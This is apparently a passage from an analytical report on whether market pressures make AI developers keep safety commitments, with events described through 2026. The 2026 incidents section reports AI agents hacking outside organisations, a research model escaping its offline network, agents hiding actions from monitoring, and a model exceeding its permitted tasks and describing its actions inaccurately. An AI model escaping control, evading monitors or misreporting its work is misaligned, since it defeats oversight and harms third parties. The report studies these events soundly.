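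Insurers are also wary of smaller AI risks. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to exclude generative AI from general liability policies using standard wording from Verisk, which drafts policy terms. A few specialist firms, such as the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, sell separate cover and audit the customer's AI system first. These firms could encourage better testing, but mostly for ordinary errors.

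### What customers will pay for

Customers have a selfish interest in some kinds of safety. Businesses let AI agents work inside their systems, and an agent that ignores its instructions could damage a customer's files as easily as it could attack a stranger. A developer can therefore expect to win business by making its agents more predictable. A filter against biological weapons, however, protects other people, and honest customers notice only that it occasionally refuses their requests.

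No public figures show whether businesses leave an AI developer when its models refuse more requests. The closest evidence concerns Claude Fable 5, an expensive Anthropic model. Kharazian said its adoption and use had been disappointing. He blamed its price and also its data-retention requirements, which he attributed to regulators. According to Сизов, some users were annoyed to learn that Anthropic had to keep their data for 30 days.

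Stored records can help both AI developers and DNA providers investigate misuse. But a month of conversations with an AI model, which may include source code and legal advice, reveals much more about a customer than a DNA order does. It is unclear how much of the disappointment was due to the price, so this case only suggests that a safeguard can reduce sales.

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense suggests that a principled refusal can win some customers and lose others. The department labelled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Ramp's *A few underrated trends in AI and software adoption* links part of the company's commercial rise to its popularity as an opponent of the Trump administration. But President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Anthropic warned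 investors that other customers might delay purchases or decide not to buy.

The public could easily understand what Anthropic had refused to do. A decision to test a model for another three weeks is much less visible, and customers can't reward a developer for a precaution they never hear about.

The largest customers could ask AI developers to be more cautious. Because 1 per cent of customers provide 80 per cent of business revenue, these few have the bargaining power that AstraZeneca had over its DNA suppliers. Kharazian has heard that customers are in the stronger position when negotiating contracts, though the terms he describes concern how much they promise to spend. In Engelhardt and Maurer's model, powerful customers impose a high standard when they expect to suffer from a supplier's carelessness. A bank would suffer if an AI agent leaked its accounts, but it has no more reason than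 anyone else to pay for protection against a pandemic.

### Employees who can leave

Employees have more influence at AI developers than at DNA synthesis companies. A synthesis company can replace someone who reviews flagged orders, but AI developers compete for a small number of researchers, and Anthropic told investors that it might fail to keep key staff. AI developers' employees also see internal test results that customers and investors do not.

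Public pressure from employees in 2026 included the July letter *Pacing the Frontier*. Later, an Anthropic employee said there was a 10 per cent chance that AI "could kill all humans". Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of SpaceX then voiced support for an industry-wide slowdown, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. The employee's statement may have influenced them, but so may the accidents of that summer. A developer can also support such a slowdown without slowing its own work until its rivals agree to one.

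Older cases show that employees can change what a company does, though not always towards caution. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and Google did not renew the contract. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and nearly all of the company's employees threatened to leave unless it reinstated him. The board agreed within days. Many of those employees were waiting to sell shares in the company at a high price.

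Anthropic's employees also hold shares and options, which would lose value if a delay slowed the company's growth. According to Mowshowitz, the employees and founders together can overrule the trust that was meant to keep the company to its mission. Employees could use that power to support a delay that shareholders dislike, if they care most about safety, or to help the founders resist one.

### Investors who read the warnings

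Anthropic's prospectus devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks. It warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words in the risk section, compared with 15,600 in Meta's.

The length proves little by itself. Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers and isn't seen as a comparable danger to humanity, used 50,400 words. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves, because shareholders can't easily claim that a company hid a danger it described at length. Disclosure law therefore gives Anthropic a reason to describe catastrophic risks but doesn't require it to reduce them.

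After a company goes public, investors can make caution harder. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* suggests that if OpenAI released a stronger model first, analysts might call Anthropic slow and too safe. On the first day of trading, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over safety and said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

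Anthropic's chief executive can resist shareholders better than most. Mowshowitz explains that a special class of share lets the founders largely control the company as long as enough of them stay. But Anthropic still needs money from future investors, who can demand a lower share price even if they can't outvote the founders.

### Being safe and appearing safe

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that the inquiry opened in the summer. According to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), the agency is looking for unfair or deceptive acts, and its investigations can lead to civil penalties. The FTC had not yet said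 whether it had found any violation.

In October the FTC sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on security incidents, safeguards and some of their marketing, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The marketing matters because a company deceives customers when its claims do not match its practice. The company can fix the mismatch by improving the practice, but toning down the claim is often cheaper. A developer that promises less about safety also gives the FTC less to investigate. The agency's power over unfair practices is harder to avoid this way, because a practice that seriously injures consumers can be unfair even if the company never lied about it.

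Each of the other motives gives a company reason to make its products safer only to the extent that outsiders can tell whether they are safe. Lawsuits over everyday harm meet this condition fairly well, because an injured person and a record of the conversation are hard to dispute. Even so, the child-safety group Common Sense Media found that some protections in ChatGPT for Teens did not work as intended, so the product may have improved OpenAI's legal position more than it protected teenagers.

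General reputation is a much weaker reason for caution, because the public sees announcements and accidents but not the chance of an accident. A dangerous release with a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster looks just like a safe one 99 times out of 100. Customers can judge how reliable an agent is in their own work, but not whether its biological safeguards would stop an expert. Employees can judge some of this, so they are the most useful source of pressure to prevent harm, if they are willing to risk their jobs and the value of their shares.

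### More to lose, but later

A defender of self-regulation can point out that an AI developer's owners have a lot to lose. At its first closing price, Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion. If an accident lowered the share price by 1 per cent, shareholders would lose $17.5 billion, which is more than the high estimate of what a seven-week delay would cost. The company also has the money to survive a delay that might bankrupt a DNA provider.

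Selling shares could even give an AI company's chief executive a financial reason to prevent a disaster that might not happen until long after they retire. Investors value a company by the profits they expect in future years, so if they thought a new model had raised the chance of ruin by one percentage point, they should immediately pay about 1 per cent less for the shares.

Investors will reward caution only if they can see that it has reduced the risk. They bought Anthropic's shares eagerly after reading 93 pages of warnings, but they could not learn from those pages whether another month of testing would make the next model safer. They can easily see a late release and weak quarterly sales. A delay could therefore lower the share price at once, and the price might never rise to reflect the lower risk.

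The losses from an accident are also uncertain and may come years later. If an accident would cost Anthropic $100 billion in five years, and its managers discount future money by 15 per cent a year because they could invest it elsewhere, the loss is equivalent to losing about $50 billion today. That doubles the reduction in risk needed to justify a seven-week delay, from 1.1 to 2.2 percentage points on the low estimate of the delay's cost, and from 15 to 30 points on the high one.

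Managers who expect the next model to decide who leads the market will demand even more. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will lose to its rivals unless its models learn to improve their successors. He also concludes that Anthropic will not slow down on its own. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Amodei's later promise to take as long as necessary.

AI developers therefore have stronger private reasons for caution than DNA providers had, but they face much higher costs. The fifth premise is wrong about protections for a developer's own users, because the risk of lawsuits and lost customers can justify spending a great deal on them. It may also be wrong about a delay of a week or two after testers find a serious fault. It is most convincing for long delays and for safeguards against rare disasters, where most of the victims would be strangers and nobody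 outside the company can tell whether the spending has improved safety.

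## What AI developers did when their safety promises became expensive

If the argument's fourth and fifth premises are right, AI developers would be expected to keep safety promises that cost little and weaken or drop those that would delay a product or make it less capable. Developers have made public safety promises since 2023, so this prediction can now be checked against their conduct.

### The White House commitments of 2023

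In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), to protect the models' weights (the numbers a thief would need to run a copy), and to report publicly what the models could and could not do.

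In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company offers rewards for reporting flaws in its AI systems. They searched what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024 and gave a company a point for each action the documents showed it had taken. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

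The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, while Apple came last with 13. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, averaged 74 per cent, and the other ten companies averaged 41. Apple's score shows that being large and famous isn't enough to make a company keep such promises.

Every company reported its model's capabilities, a practice Wang and colleagues describe as "clearly incentivized by market forces". The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The paper's results section gives 22.9 per cent, but its scores for individual companies fit the lower figure.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered all the risks named in the commitments.

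A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept its promise, which doesn't prove that the company broke it. The companies had not agreed to publish most of this information, and publishing details of their security could help a thief. Some high scores also mean little, because many of the fourteen companies that got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound made no models that produce either.

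The study is only a weak test of the argument, because most of the commitments impose add-on costs. A company can run a reward scheme or publish a report without holding back a model. The scores do show that outsiders could confirm only about half of what the companies had said they would do, even though most of the promises were fairly cheap to keep.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

OpenAI made a more expensive promise in the same month. It set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves, and said it would devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured so far to the problem over four years. OpenAI could otherwise have used that computing power to train new models or serve customers.

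The promise was smaller than it sounded because it applied only to the computing power OpenAI had at the time. If the company's supply later grew tenfold, the promised amount would be 2 per cent of the total.

In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get the computing power it needed. *Fortune* reported that month, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that the team never received its 20 per cent and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. OpenAI had not explained how it would measure the share, so outsiders can't tell exactly how far short it fell.

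This case fits the argument well. ChatGPT had become a commercial success, the safety team wanted scarce chips that the product also needed, and the product seems to have been given priority. No accident had strengthened the team's position.

### OpenAI's provision for careless rivals

In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises to protect a model with "High" capability before releasing it. A High model would significantly increase an existing danger, for example by making a known kind of weapon easier to build. A "Critical" model would create an unprecedented danger, and OpenAI promises to protect it during development as well.

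This promise would cost OpenAI the most if a rival sold an equally capable model without the safeguards. OpenAI therefore reserved the right to "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" once it had confirmed that this had happened. It would first have to conclude that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer".

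There is a reasonable case for relaxing safeguards when a rival's are weaker. If criminals can already get dangerous help from the rival's model, a strict filter at OpenAI annoys its customers and stops few criminals. But the case is weaker when the danger is that the model itself might escape control, because a second such model adds to the danger no matter how careless the first developer was.

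The final condition also sets a low minimum for safeguards. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10, and OpenAI's score 8 when a rival releases a dangerous model whose safeguards score 2. OpenAI could drop to 3 and still be more protective than the rival. The condition about overall risk might rule this out, but OpenAI would decide whether it does.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the provision when it appeared. The Decoder noted that the new framework came shortly after reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. There is no public sign that OpenAI has used the provision, so OpenAI qualified its promise before a rival had made it hard to keep.

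### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In 2023 Anthropic made a stronger promise. It would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Oxford research institute GovAI.

Anthropic kept the pledge when doing so first cost it money. In May 2025 it introduced stricter safeguards, which it calls ASL-3, for models that might help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. It acted as a precaution, without an accident forcing the decision and without being sure that the models had crossed the threshold. The safeguards included classifiers, and in tests an early version of these raised computing costs by nearly a quarter. Some other developers later introduced similar filters against biological weapons.

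But in the same month, Anthropic made the security part of the standard easier to meet. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that the company no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who steals the model's weights. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around the filters, and that the few employees who might be able to steal the weights added little to it.

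Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause on 24 February 2026. It now distinguishes between what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do and a more ambitious set of safeguards that it recommends for the whole industry. It says of the recommended safeguards that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic (2026) explained the change in a post the same day. It had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place at "reasonable costs to the operation of the company", but thought that later ones might be impossible without help. As an example, it cited a RAND report that describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic had also hoped that dangerous test results would persuade governments and other developers to act. But the results were ambiguous, and the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety.

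Competition was also part of the reason. An Anthropic executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reports.

Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained. If a competitor introduces a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to catch up, but not necessarily to delay.

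These rules closely match the inequality for when a company pays for safety. Anthropic promises to delay when it would lose little to rivals, either because none is close or because all of them are being careful. It doesn't promise to delay in a close race with one careless competitor, when a delay would lose it the most. The lead among AI models typically changes hands about every seven weeks, so Anthropic should rarely be far ahead. The condition that all rivals are careful fails if even one leading developer has weak safeguards.

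In return, Anthropic promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, in some cases with a review by outside experts. It also set itself public safety goals, though it says these are not hard commitments. It revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026.

In Anthropic's defence, it could have kept the pledge on paper by defining the later safeguards so loosely that it would always meet them. It says it considered this but decided it would undermine the policy's purpose. Anthropic also said that the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful rivals went ahead, had not yet arisen, which means it dropped its most expensive promise before having to keep it.

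### The incidents and pauses of 2026

The July attack on Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. Fortune (2026) reports that the models also hacked four other services. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 AI agents took part in the attack.

Other developers then found similar problems. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. Meta said in August that one of its models had hacked another company during a cybersecurity evaluation, according to MacRumors (2026).

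The table lists what OpenAI and Anthropic stopped over the following months. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards success.

| Company and month | What it stopped | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
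| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
| Anthropic, August | External cybersecurity evaluations and higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks | Product releases |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and internal tool use with its most capable models | 11 days | Sales of released models |
| OpenAI, September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled | Work on the underlying model |

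### August: stricter security and a slower release

Besides the attack, OpenAI had another reason to slow down in August. On 7 August it said it could not rule out Critical hacking skills in GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), it expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. This was broadly what OpenAI had promised in its framework for a model that might be Critical. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking skills.

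Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI used the two-week training pause to strengthen its research environments, attack them to look for weaknesses, and expand its monitoring. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, and later wrote in *Path to Astra* that it had restarted it on 28 August.

OpenAI wrote that meeting the new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figure. The delay to customers was probably short. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the slowdown, and confirmed that the model was Critical, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that the release was initially limited to businesses so that they could fix weaknesses in their own systems. OpenAI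 had not published an earlier release date, so the delay could have been anything from a few days to several weeks.

On 31 August, Anthropic described its own pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It released Claude Fable 5.1 the next day, so the pause did not stop it from selling new models. The two companies slowed some of their work at about the same time, but each had found its own problem, and neither is known to have waited for the other. Meanwhile, xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August.

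### September: a second escape and a cancelled model

On 20 September an OpenAI research model, which was supposed to train without internet access, got through a gap in the network's filters and contacted a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. The harm seems to have been small, but OpenAI extended the pause to all its most capable models.

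Its rivals kept launching new models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, Reuters reported, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, with restricted access at first.

During the pause, on 28 September, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) describes tests in which the model went beyond its permitted tasks and described its actions inaccurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects.

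The strongest evidence in the record against the argument is that OpenAI gave up a whole release of its flagship model because of test results. This was not the model that had escaped on 20 September. Customers would have valued the new model's greater persistence. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* explains that it was less likely to abandon a difficult task, but that OpenAI struggled to combine this with respect for the limits users set.

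The decision may still have cost OpenAI less than it seems, because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and stayed on sale. Business customers would also have noticed and minded the faults, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to fix them, which it would not have for a safeguard against biological weapons.

### From October to December

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce it until 23 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company tested its repairs by having teams of AI agents try to escape. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, and some agents reached the live internet. OpenAI patched the flaws and tightened its network security. The company said no escape route was both easy to use and hidden from its monitoring.

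Outsiders could not fully confirm that the repairs worked. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told both groups it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. By then the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

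On 18 November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview of its safeguards from training to release. Five days later, less than two months after cancelling another release, it began offering a version of a newer model, GPT-6.2 Sol, for ordinary chats in ChatGPT, MacRumors reports. The version number doesn't show whether the new model came out of the work on GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Two readings of the pauses

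On a generous reading, the events of 2026 show that AI developers will bear product costs even when no law requires it. OpenAI's two general training pauses totaled 25 days, about a sixth of the five months from July to November. Pausing for that long could cost a large developer between hundreds of millions and several billion dollars if it delayed the next model by the same amount. Competition therefore does not make such restraint impossible.

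On a less generous reading, companies accept these costs only briefly and only after an accident. Both of OpenAI's training pauses followed an escape by its own models, and Anthropic's August pause followed the discovery of its own break-ins. An accident gives even a purely selfish company reasons to pause, because its managers learn that the danger is real, lawsuits become more likely, and officials start asking questions. The Federal Trade Commission opened its inquiry into AI developers that same summer. OpenAI also had an obvious interest in stopping its agents from attacking anyone else.

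A short pause does not prove that a commitment is weak, since a careful company that can repair a fault in 11 days has no reason to wait for 50. But because engineers could repair these faults quickly, the pauses were not a severe test. A severe test would be a fault that nobody could fix for six months while rivals released better models. The cancelled release comes closest, but OpenAI could keep selling the previous version.

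The record is also incomplete, because it depends mostly on what companies chose to announce. A developer that found a serious fault and continued anyway would probably not have said so. Some delays may never have become public. Anthropic might not have disclosed that it had delayed training a powerful model if it hadn't needed to file a prospectus.

The less generous reading fits the pauses in training, but not every case of restraint. No accident prompted Anthropic to introduce its ASL-3 safeguards in 2025, and OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of a test, although months of earlier incidents may have made it more cautious. Some restrictions have also lasted for months. OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, from February to November 2019 for fear of misuse, but it was not yet selling access to its models. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos to select companies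 because the model could exploit the security flaws it found, MacRumors reports. Anthropic gave up sales by doing this, but it kept selling its other models. None of these cases shows that a developer would spend months holding back the models its business depends on while rivals sold better ones. Anthropic decided in February that it could not promise to do so alone.

### Requests to slow down together

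On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, having the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to accepting outside evaluators whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman agreed with the essay and said OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk replied "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI.

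The step that Anthropic took alone, bringing in outside evaluators, was the least burdensome. Evaluators need desks, access and some staff time, but they don't have to delay a release. Anthropic left the pace of development, which determines who leads the market, for joint action. Its February policy had made the same division. Evaluators could still make joint action easier because, as Fudenberg and Koh suggest, they leave a rival less time to speed up in secret.

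OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety rules three days before the essay, Reuters reported. Like the DNA companies that want compulsory screening, it would gain from a law that bound its rivals too. But asking for a law takes little effort, and the request shows only what OpenAI says it would accept if everyone had to. We can't infer from it what OpenAI would do without a law.

On 15 September, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. His example supports the view that each company can decide for itself when to wait. But one large developer that refuses to coordinate can spoil an agreement among the others, who will worry about losing customers to it.

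### The accord and the state laws

Two weeks later Meta did sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, alongside OpenAI and Anthropic. The Associated Press reported that the signatories agreed to safety controls, audits and a board committee. These are all add-on costs, which may be why both supporters and opponents of a slowdown could sign. Donald Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, and on the day he signed it he vowed never to "stifle" AI.

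*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI, from court oversight of sentencing software to the EU's AI Act, and calls AI developers' voluntary commitments the weakest institutional design of the six. The paper reflects one analyst's judgement. It includes voluntary commitments because they are the rules that govern the most capable systems in practice, and that reason is hard to dispute.

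Some US states do have binding rules. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will follow in January 2027. Both require large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Under SB 53, California can also fine a company for failing to follow its own published framework. The company's promises are therefore legally binding, but it still writes them and can change them as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

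OpenAI and Anthropic both keep documents for their legal duties separate from their voluntary safety policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the company's Preparedness Framework covers its own approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic has a similar compliance document alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Separate documents are practical because each law defines its terms differently. They probably also make it harder for a state to fine either company for changing or breaking its more ambitious voluntary promises.

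The penalties are small for companies of this size. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, while on the lowest estimate a one-week delay would cost Anthropic $22 million in revenue. A developer that considered only the fine would pay it and release the model. The EU's AI Act allows larger fines, up to 3 per cent of a general-purpose AI developer's worldwide annual turnover. Anthropic took in $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and 3 per cent of that is about $1 billion, close to the low estimate for a seven-week delay.
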